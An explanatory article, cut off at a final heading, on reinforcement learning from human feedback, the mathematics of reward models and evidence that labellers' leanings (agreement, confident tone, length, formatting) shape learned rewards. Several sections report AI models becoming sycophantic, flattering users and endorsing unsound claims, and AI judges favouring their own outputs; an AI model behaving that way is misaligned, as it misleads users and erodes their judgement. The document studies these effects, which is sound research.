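# Human preference priors in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and whether they dominate the learned reward

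## How a reward is learned from human comparisons, and what a preference prior is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI models, today mostly language models, on people's choices between alternative outputs. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward, such as the score in a video game. Nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards a helpful answer or a tactful letter, so developers who use RLHF show people two or more responses to the same request and ask which is better. They then fit a second model, called the reward model, to predict these choices. Its scores are the learned reward, which the developers use in place of a formula when they train the language model further.

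The labellers who compare responses are usually paid contractors. Their choices reflect the quality of the answers, but also their own tastes, values and habits. Some may prefer long answers, or sycophantic ones, which endorse what the user already believes even when it is false. A leaning of this kind is a human preference prior. The reward model is trained on the labellers' choices but not their reasons, so it can learn the leaning along with the judgement of quality.

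### From simulated robots to language models

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to 2011, when two research groups independently proposed inferring a system's goal from comparisons between behaviours instead of numerical rewards. Later work usually cites *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). In that study, contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip, taking three to five seconds per pair. They gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, yet about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that seems hard to specify with a reward formula.

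Researchers then applied the method to text, starting with summaries. In 2022, OpenAI extended it to a broad range of written requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting models, called InstructGPT, which were built from the language model GPT-3. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT followed later that year and made the method widely known.

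### The pipeline, step by step

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as "a three-part system" that collects human preferences, trains a reward model, and optimises the language model against it. InstructGPT is a useful example because its developers published a lot about each part.

The process begins with prompts. Most of OpenAI's came from customers trying out earlier models, and over 96% of the data was in English. For about 13,000 prompts OpenAI had example answers, written by labellers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The fine-tuned model is the base model in the sense that matters for RLHF, the model as it stands before preference training. (Elsewhere the term often means the raw model, before any fine-tuning.)

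For each of some 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine responses, most of them written by the fine-tuned model. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36. These labels are relative, and Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternatives. When the candidates are about equally good, or equally wrong, labellers have to choose on some basis other than correctness, and this is where their leanings can have the most influence.

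About 40 contractors did this work for Ouyang and colleagues. They had passed a screening test, followed written instructions, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. To save money, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each. When several contractors labelled the same comparison, they agreed about 73% of the time.

The reward model starts as a copy of a language model. The developers remove its last layer, which predicts words, and make it produce a single number for each pair of prompt and response. They then train it so that these scores match the labellers' choices as closely as possible. In the last step, the language model answers about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and the reinforcement learning algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the language model towards answers that score well. This step uses no human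 labels, so labellers can't correct any leaning the reward model has picked up unless the developers collect a new round of labels.

### The mathematics

Write x for a prompt, y for a response and r(x, y) for the reward. Almost all of this work relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers response y₁ to response y₂:

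P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to", and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same amount to every reward does not change the predictions, which depend only on differences, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward.

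To fit the reward model, developers look for the r that makes the recorded choices most probable. They minimise the loss

L(r) = −E log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the response the labeller chose, y_l is the one the labeller passed over, and E is the average over all comparisons in the dataset. The loss is small when the chosen response has much the higher reward, and grows when the order is wrong.

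These two lines rest on several assumptions. Liu and colleagues note that the standard model treats all labellers as if they shared one set of preferences. The model also implies that labellers hardly ever err when the difference in reward is large. Christiano and colleagues found this implausible, so they added a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Finally, the model reduces everything that influenced a labeller's choice to a single number. Lambert lists these influences in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, but also the labeller's psychology and culture and the interface used for the comparison. The loss has no separate term for any of these, so a choice counts the same whether the reason for it was good or bad.

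In the last step the language model should earn a high reward without straying far from where it began. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) the same probability for the base model. Training maximises

E r(x, y) − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

where E is now the average over prompts and over the model's own responses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π; it is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the base model. Developers include this penalty because the reward model is reliable only for text like the text it was fitted on, and because without it the model could collapse onto a handful of top-scoring responses.

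The problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy π* maximizes the objective, which for each prompt can be rewritten as β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*. Training thus multiplies the base model's probability for each response by a factor that rises exponentially with the reward.

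The strength of the trained model's preference depends heavily on β. Suppose that labellers choose response A over response B 60% of the time, that the base model is equally likely to write either, and that the reward model has captured the 60% exactly. The labellers' odds for A are then 1.5 to 1, and the trained model's odds are 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. With β = 1 the model reproduces the labellers' split, while with β = 0.1 it writes A about 58 times as often as B. Real training only approximates this exact solution, but a smaller β clearly pushes the model further towards A. The formula gives the same result whether A was better or merely more to the labellers' taste.

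Rafailov and colleagues also rearranged the formula to fit the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, still contains a reward, β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), but does not compute it as a separate step. It uses the same labels as before, with the same leanings in them.

### What human comparisons still do in 2026

Labellers are no longer the only source of a reward. Developers can ask another language model to compare the responses, which is called AI feedback. They can also add written rules, as in Constitutional AI, where a model criticises and revises responses using a list of principles, and its judgements become the preference labels. For a sum or a piece of code, a program can check the answer.

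*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes a shift from human to AI judges. Developers switch to save money, to reduce variability, and because people often agree too little about complex reasoning or code to give a usable signal. Lambert assigns checkable rewards to questions that have a right answer and preferences to questions that don't, such as which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder.

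Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He says professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models, and even a small contract can cost around half a million dollars and run for six weeks. Some chat products also show users two responses and ask them to pick one, though not every company trains on those choices.

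So human biases can still influence current models, mainly in open-ended writing, advice and conversation, but outsiders cannot tell how much. Replacing human labellers with AI judges does not obviously remove this influence. Song reports that AI judges tend to favour longer responses, the option presented first, and text from their own family of models. A developer who makes this switch therefore exchanges one set of biases for another, and the two sets may overlap because many AI judges were themselves trained on human comparisons.

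### What a preference prior is

A human preference prior, or leaning for short, is something labellers bring to the task that affects their choices apart from how well a response does what the prompt asked. In principle, researchers can test for a leaning by showing labellers two responses that do the job equally well but differ in one trait, such as length. If labellers pick the longer one well over half the time, they have a leaning towards length.

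People can dispute what "equally well" means, and the answer depends on the labellers' role, so a leaning is not necessarily a fault. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes labellers who extend the designers' judgement, labellers who supply evidence about some fact, and labellers who have authority of their own as representatives of the public. A labeller's taste for formal prose is an error if the job is to extend the judgement of designers who did not ask for formality, but it is part of what the reward ought to record if the labeller speaks for the public.

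Leanings come from three sources. Some are tastes that most people share. In a test with 50 people recruited online, *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) found that 21 categories of preference covered more than 90% of the reasons for their choices. This suggests that people compare responses using fairly few criteria, though two people can care about the same criterion and have opposite preferences.

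Other leanings are specific to one pool of labellers. InstructGPT's labellers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to these labellers and the researchers who instructed them, rather than to human values in general.

The rest arise during labelling, from the wording of the instructions, the layout of the screen or a passing change of mind. Their effect can be large. When *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) removed the least consistent labellers from existing datasets, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

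The distinction matters for remedies because hiring different labellers can change a leaning particular to one pool, but will do little about a taste that everybody has. It is hard to draw from the data. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT hedged too much, even on simple questions. They suspected this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, so labellers may have rewarded hedging and the reward model learned to do the same. It is hard to say whether that leaning belongs to the labellers or to the people who wrote the instructions. The researchers also split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of labellers in the excluded group 69.6% of the time. Most of what the models learned was evidently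 common to the whole pool, but the experiment does not show whether that was a shared sense of quality or a shared taste.

The word "prior" can be confusing because it can also refer to the base model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula for π* as an instance of Bayes' rule, in which the base model's probabilities, π_ref, are the prior and the reward is the evidence that updates them. The labellers' leanings are part of the reward, r. Either the base model or these leanings can distort the trained model independently of the other. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that the base model can pass on a bias of its own through the KL penalty.

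A human preference prior also differs from a Bayesian prior over reward functions, which is a statistician's starting guess about what people want, made before any comparisons are collected. Christiano and colleagues mention work from 2012 that fitted a reward with Bayesian inference. The Bayesian prior loses influence as data accumulate, but the human preference prior does not, because it is in the data. More labels from people with the same leaning only increase the reward model's confidence in it.

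The full phrase "human preference prior" does not appear to have a settled use in research on RLHF, where most writers speak of biases. Similar terms have other meanings. In active inference, a theory in which an agent acts to bring about the observations it prefers, "preference priors" is an established term for those preferred observations, as in *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024). *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) uses "human prior" when discussing what a language model learns from internet text. *Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences via a Bayesian Approach* (2023) builds a "prior preference distribution" from the labels themselves.

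### Three claims that are easy to run together

The worry about preference priors consists of three claims. The first is that leanings enter the learned reward. The second is that training against the reward enlarges them, so that a trait becomes more common in the trained model than in the base model. The third and strongest is that leanings dominate the reward, meaning that on some set of prompts the leaning, rather than the quality of the answers, decides which response gets the higher reward.

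Labellers' preference for a trait can make it much more common without dominating the reward, as a toy example shows. Let r(x, y) = q(x, y) + b · t(x, y), where q measures quality, t is 1 if the response has the trait (agreeing with the user, say) and 0 otherwise, and b is the weight that the labellers' preference gives the trait. The preference has entered the reward if b is above zero. If the trait is unrelated to quality, training multiplies the odds of seeing it by exp(b/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. With b = 0.2 and β = 0.1, that is a factor of about 7. Yet the preference changes which of two responses ranks higher only when the worse one has the trait, the better one lacks it, and their quality differs by less than 0.2. Even with b above zero, the trait may not spread at all if the responses that have it are bad enough in other ways.

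Each claim needs its own measurement. To test whether a preference for a trait enters the reward, researchers need pairs of equal quality in which only one response has the trait, so they can check whether labellers and the reward model both favour it. Even if both do, the labels may not be the cause, since reward models also carry over values from the language models they start from, as *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found. A cleaner test trains two reward models from the same starting point on labels that differ only in how strongly they favour the trait.

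One can test whether training amplifies a trait by holding the reward fixed, varying how strongly training optimises it, and counting how often the trait appears before and after. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the problem this way. It also gives a reason not to rely on average rewards. Under strong optimisation, a few sycophantic responses with extremely high rewards can outweigh the rest, even if honest corrections score better on average.

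Dominance is the hardest to establish. It requires pairs in which quality and leaning favour different responses, and a judgement of quality that doesn't come from the same labellers, such as a checkable fact or an expert's opinion. Dominance is then measured as the share of prompts on which the reward ranks the worse response first. That share applies to the prompts tested and should not be generalised far beyond them. Even a faint leaning will decide the ranking when two responses are nearly equal in quality, with little harm to the user, but only a strong leaning will rank a plainly wrong answer first.

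## What labellers favour apart from the quality of an answer

Labellers' preference for a single trait is hard to isolate because responses that differ in one trait usually differ in others too. A longer answer often contains more information, and a confident one may come from a model that is more accurate on the subject. Some researchers use labellers' existing comparisons to estimate how much each trait counts when the others are equal. This method can draw on thousands of ordinary choices, but it adjusts only for traits that somebody measured. Other researchers edit a response to change one trait and ask people to judge the result, which can show cause and effect if the edit changed nothing else.

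### Agreement with the user

The best-known statistical analysis comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They drew 15,000 comparisons at random from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 then judged, for each pair, which response had more of each of 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness, humour and concision, or whether the two were tied. With these judgements the researchers fitted the model

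P(A ≻ B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

where φᵢ is +1 if response A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 for a tie, and αᵢ is the weight of that feature in labellers' choices. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the difference in reward written as a weighted sum of named features.

The fitted weights predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out data. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same dataset, predicted about 72%, so the 23 features captured most of what a much larger model could learn. No single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. A response with that advantage but otherwise equal would be chosen about 56% of the time, equivalent to a reward difference of 0.24.

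Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was one of the strongest predictors of which response labellers chose. Sharma and colleagues combined agreement with what the user stated and agreement with what the user implied into one feature, because the model could not reliably separate their effects. Truthfulness also raised a response's chances of being chosen. To test the ranking of features, the researchers refitted the model six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and then again with individual features hidden. Agreement with the user stayed near the top throughout, although an authoritative tone sometimes predicted choices better.

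These results show that agreement with the user was one of many influences on labellers' choices. They do not show that labellers rewarded sycophancy, because GPT-4 judged which response agreed better with the user but not whether the user was right. Agreeing is part of a good answer when the user's belief is true, or when the user has a preference, such as for vegetarian recipes.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. They used an AI grader to judge whether each claim by a user was valid and how far each response endorsed it. The grader matched human verdicts on about 92% of test items. They applied it to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena, since renamed Arena, is a public website where visitors vote between answers from two models. For Community Alignment,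 labellers in five countries compared four responses at a time. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the chosen response endorsed the user more than its rival did, minus the share in which it endorsed the user less, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
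| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and much of it concerns claims that deserved agreement. The datasets disagree on the bottom row, which matters most for sycophancy. Arena's voters favoured agreement with unsound moral claims more than agreement with valid facts, while Community Alignment's labellers slightly penalised agreement with the unsound claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the task may explain some of this, since Arena's voters pick whichever answer they personally like. Lambert, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, asks whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the responses, given the risk of sycophancy. The gaps in the table are raw differences, so an agreeable response may have won for another reason, such as being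 clearer.

Experiments give more direct evidence. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, then asked five crowdworkers to choose between a response that corrected the user, with an explanation, and a persuasive one that agreed. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that the AI model Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true. They could not look anything up and did not hold the user's belief themselves, so those who chose the sycophantic response were probably persuaded by it rather than pleased to be agreed with.

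*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) comes closer to measuring the pleasure of being agreed with. It reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read either a reply that affirmed the poster's behaviour or one that sided with the forum. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight turns, and the researchers varied whether the model affirmed or disapproved of the participant's behaviour.

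Participants rated the affirming responses about 9 to 15% higher in quality, a difference of 0.46 to 0.90 points on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the affirming model more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. But after the live chats, people who had talked to the affirming model were 25% more convinced that they were in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

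In the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict provides a standard of quality independent of the participants. The live chats have no such standard, since nobody heard the other side. The ratings are also limited evidence about labellers, because each participant saw only one version, and a labeller who compares two might notice what the flattering one leaves out. There was also no neutral condition, because people often read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from a dislike of being criticised.

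*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found no such leaning. People chose sycophantic responses about 50% of the time, as they would by chance, while AI judges chose them 75 to 85% of the time. Perhaps people favour agreement mainly when their own conduct or convictions are at stake, which would also fit the Arena figures for moral claims, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Confidence, warmth and praise

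An early experiment shows how a preference for a confident tone can mislead people who are trying to judge accurately. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable, or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the responses from 1 to 5, and another marked errors in the responses. The researchers then checked a subset themselves.

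The crowdworkers reported factual errors in 7.1% of the cautious responses, 4.3% of the ordinary ones and 2.2% of the assertive ones. The researchers found errors in 12.5%, 20.3% and 24.6%, respectively. The crowdworkers therefore reported the fewest errors in the assertive responses, which contained the most. These error rates are for models from 2023, but the crowdworkers' mistake concerns how people read, so it may well persist with newer models.

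Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, which could mean that confident answers seem better or that better answers seem confident. Responses written under hidden instructions to sound assertive scored slightly higher than ordinary ones, and those written to sound cautious scored lowest, which supports the first explanation. However, 24% of the cautious responses were refusals, compared with 3.5% of ordinary ones, and a user has good reason to mark down a refusal.

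Warmth seems to matter less than affirmation. Cheng and colleagues also varied the style of the reply in one of their experiments with imagined conflicts, giving some participants a warm, human-like version and others a neutral, machine-like one. The style had no significant effect on rated quality, but participants gave higher ratings to replies that told them they were right.

The evidence on praise is thinner. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) extended the statistical analysis of Chatbot Arena's votes to include emojis and how positive a response sounds. Arena cautions that this analysis is observational and that positive answers may also tend to be better ones. Praise is especially hard to separate from agreement, since telling users that their plan is excellent both praises them and agrees with them.

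### Length and formatting

Researchers report a preference for longer responses more often than any other leaning, but estimates of its size vary widely. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people say they want from AI with how they rate actual responses. After controlling for prompt, model and screen position, responses one standard deviation longer than average received 5.56 more rating points. Ratings were 1.93 points higher for the same increase in lists and headings, and 2.14 points lower for the same increase in refusals or disclaimers. Length had the strongest association with ratings, but participants' stated priorities did not include it because the survey had not asked about it.

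Such averages are a poor guide to any single choice. Later in the conversations, participants rated two responses from the same model, and the weights estimated from the first turn predicted the preferred one in only 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, against 50% by chance. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports an even weaker pattern in its data, where chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings rose with length only until the responses became repetitive.

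Length can nonetheless affect which model appears to be best. Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to its visitors' votes, with one strength θ for each AI model. To separate style from substance, its developers added a term for style:

P(A ≻ B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ · s)

Here s contains the differences between the two responses in length and in formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text, and γ is the weight of each difference. If long answers win votes regardless of which model wrote them, that advantage is counted in γ instead of θ. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group that ran the site, reports that the ranking changed after the group adjusted for style in this way. Length had the largest weight by far, and Arena calls the effects of formatting "second order".

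A trait's position in the response may also matter. Lambert describes a prefix bias, in which the beginning of a response disproportionately influences the choice.

### How preferences differ between datasets

All of these studies tested traits that the researchers had thought of beforehand. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead derived the traits from the data. For each pair of responses, they converted both into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learned 32 recurring features and rebuilt each difference from about four of them. A language model described each feature, and they kept only the descriptions that also fitted new pairs. Finally, they estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred,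 with length held constant.

They applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code. The table shows some results for five of them, in percentage points. PRISM consists largely of conversations about values and controversial topics, and the Reddit data come from the site's users rather than hired labellers.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
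|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Uses a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
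| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |

Only the preferences for direct, on-topic answers and for structured formatting held across the datasets. Formatting looks far more important here than in Arena's own analysis. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's win rate by 48 points, although Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the labellers preferred paragraphs.

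Most other preferences varied by dataset, and some reversed. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Emphasising harms and drawbacks helped on Reddit but hurt in Community Alignment. Developers often combine several datasets, so they may be training on contradictory preferences.

The candidate responses also limit which preferences a dataset can show, because labellers cannot choose between two responses on a trait that both share. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and varied mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the topic. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses expressing different values, so labellers chose more between different kinds of content. Two groups of labellers with identical tastes could therefore produce datasets with quite different apparent preferences.

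Movva and colleagues measured how well the features predicted labellers' choices using AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features averaged 0.672, while a reward model trained on the same data averaged 0.766. They calculated that the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The features also matched labellers' own explanations of their choices fairly well. In Community Alignment, 60.4% of written explanations matched at least one of the features active in that pair of answers, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

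The 67% is not the share of choices that leanings decide, because the features include directness and relevance, which most people would count as quality, and because even the reward model left much of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

### When a leaning is an error

Labellers can have good reasons for a preference, even when calling it a "bias" implies that they were wrong. A longer answer can be more complete, a list can be easier to use than a paragraph, and someone in distress may need a kind reply more than a thorough one. LMSYS makes this point about its own adjustment for style, noting that people care about how an answer is written as well as its content. Adjusting a ranking for length could therefore also remove some of the credit that a thorough model deserves.

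One way to tell whether a trait matters in itself is to compare cases where it varies and quality does not. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) does this for AI judges that score answers against a list of criteria. The judges rewarded completeness rather than length. Models whose answers averaged about 230 characters scored almost the same overall as models whose answers averaged about 520 (0.875 and 0.868). On any given question, longer answers tended to score higher, with a typical correlation of 0.60 to 0.74, because the more complete answer was usually the longer one. Hu et al. (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, likewise found that length affected AI judges through the amount of information in a response.

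The same separation is difficult with people, who do not usually score against a fixed list. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes an attempt to separate length from quality. In the original experiment, the better of two texts was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so the researchers could not tell which property people were responding to. They then produced longer texts at the lower quality levels and asked 12 of the original participants to judge again. They concluded that this still did not isolate length, because the longer texts may have contained more useful analysis, and rewriting them may have changed their quality in other ways.

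The case for calling a preference an error is stronger where there is an independent standard. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave crowdworkers, experts and AI models answers with deliberate flaws, and found that answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. That ordering is wrong for anyone who wants a correct answer. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer and tended to do worse on the criteria that matter for safety.

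Labellers' preferences can also be judged against their own aims. Hosking's crowdworkers were trying to find errors and found fewer when the tone was confident, so the tone hindered them. Many of Cheng's participants described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view. If they valued it for being impartial, they were mistaken, whether or not it was reasonable to want support.

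No such test is available when people like something and there is no further fact to check, as with a poem or the tone of a condolence letter. Statistical analysis cannot help much either. It can show that a trait correlates with being chosen, but Movva and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure their features caused the choices.

Even when labellers choose well, a reward model can learn the wrong thing from their choices. Labellers in Community Alignment showed a strong preference against sustainability, although 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked, so labellers had good reason to prefer the other responses. A reward model trained on those choices might still mark down any mention of sustainability, including in answers to people who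 want to know about it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the same risk for agreement. If labellers rightly favour responses that endorse valid claims, a model may learn that endorsing the user is good in general.

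## Unstable judgements and errors that labellers miss

Asking what labellers favour only makes sense if their choices reflect a preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some RLHF labels are answers of this kind. Labellers with a firm preference can also be wrong, for example when they have three minutes to check an answer that needs thirty.

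### Labels without a settled preference

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to cooperate or avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, after finding that people asked the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. Offering "I don't know" as an option in a survey can greatly change the distribution of answers.

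In other cases people do form a preference, but only when asked, and they build it from whatever considerations come to mind. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. One sign is a framing effect, where people choose differently depending on whether they hear of a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate. Another is a preference reversal, where people choose A over B but give B the higher score.

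Labellers may also read the same question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive or practical. Each can be consistent, so asking the same labeller twice will not reveal the problem. Their disagreement looks like a difference in values, although a clearer question might remove it.

The damage from such labels depends on how people choose when they have no preference. Suppose that 80% of labellers with an opinion prefer response A, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.39. If 30% of the labels come from people who choose at random, A wins only 71% of comparisons and the fitted difference falls to 0.90. The reward model still ranks A first, but by a smaller margin. But if people without an opinion choose by a trait such as length, their labels bias the reward toward that trait.

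### How often labellers contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two public datasets in which the same person scored similar items. In PRISM, people scored a model's responses during conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers used embeddings to find prompts with similar meanings, and counted a pair as inconsistent if one person's scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of such differences.

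By this measure, 19.9% of pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 35.7% in PluriHarms (240 of 673) were inconsistent. The typical labeller contradicted themselves on 56.4% of their own pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. One person in PRISM gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the model offered to help. One person in PluriHarms gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to much the same request in different words.

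The totals probably overstate how often people contradicted themselves. In 70 of PRISM's 136 inconsistent pairs, the prompts were identical but the responses differed, so the person may have had good reason to score the responses differently. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. In the three they judged equivalent, 29.2% of people's scores differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. An appendix also gives PRISM an inconsistency rate of 54.9% across 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, which is hard to reconcile with the 19.9% figure.

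To find out why people contradicted themselves, the researchers examined the 44 cases in PRISM where the prompt, response and model were all the same. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, all about pleasantries or simple facts. Another 14 looked like constructed preferences. For example, one labeller gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases suggested inattention or confusion, such as a score of 47 for a response that just repeated the user's words. The last case appeared to be a real but unsettled opinion.

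Forty-four cases are too few to estimate how common each type is. The classification was also partly circular, because the researchers considered whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. Once they had decided that nobody could have a preference about a greeting, they were bound to classify inconsistent scores for greetings as non-attitudes.

### Whether this is ordinary noise

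Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters in PluriHarms tended to rate prompts as less harmful. For each person and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, they divided the variance of the person's ratings within the theme by the variance of random selections from all that person's ratings. People with above-median ratios, meaning less consistent ratings, rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful, on average, than people below the median. Random noise averages out over many labels, but more labels from the same mixture of people would not remove this difference.

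They also address two other versions of the objection. The first is that a better statistical model could absorb the noise, for instance by estimating each labeller's reliability. They accept that such models exist, but argue that an answer with no information needs different treatment from one that depends on the question's wording. The second is that the labellers weren't paying attention. They reply that people who passed attention checks also contradicted themselves, and that contradictions varied with wording and content. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency between people, so developers could not easily screen for consistency when hiring.

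The claim about direction matters most here, and it depends on whether the ratio measures inconsistency. A labeller who carefully distinguishes mild from severe prompts about self-harm will have high variance within that theme, while one who rates them all at 100 will have none. The second labeller is stricter but not obviously more reliable. The finding that filtering out inconsistent labellers flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts also needs caution. In the simulation described in an appendix, panels of five consistent labellers changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of five inconsistent labellers changed it on 11. It is unclear how these counts produce the 18.6% figure. Verdicts near the midpoint of the scale could also flip with almost any change of panel.

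Both datasets contain scores for single items, whereas RLHF usually relies on comparisons. Someone in a harsh mood may score two responses lower than usual and still rank them in the same order. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two outputs can be more direct, and that many judgements of clear differences in quality are probably stable. They leave open whether filtering labels by consistency would improve a reward model. Their evidence shows that some labels reflect no settled preference, but not what share of ordinary comparisons this affects.

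### Judging outcomes or decisions

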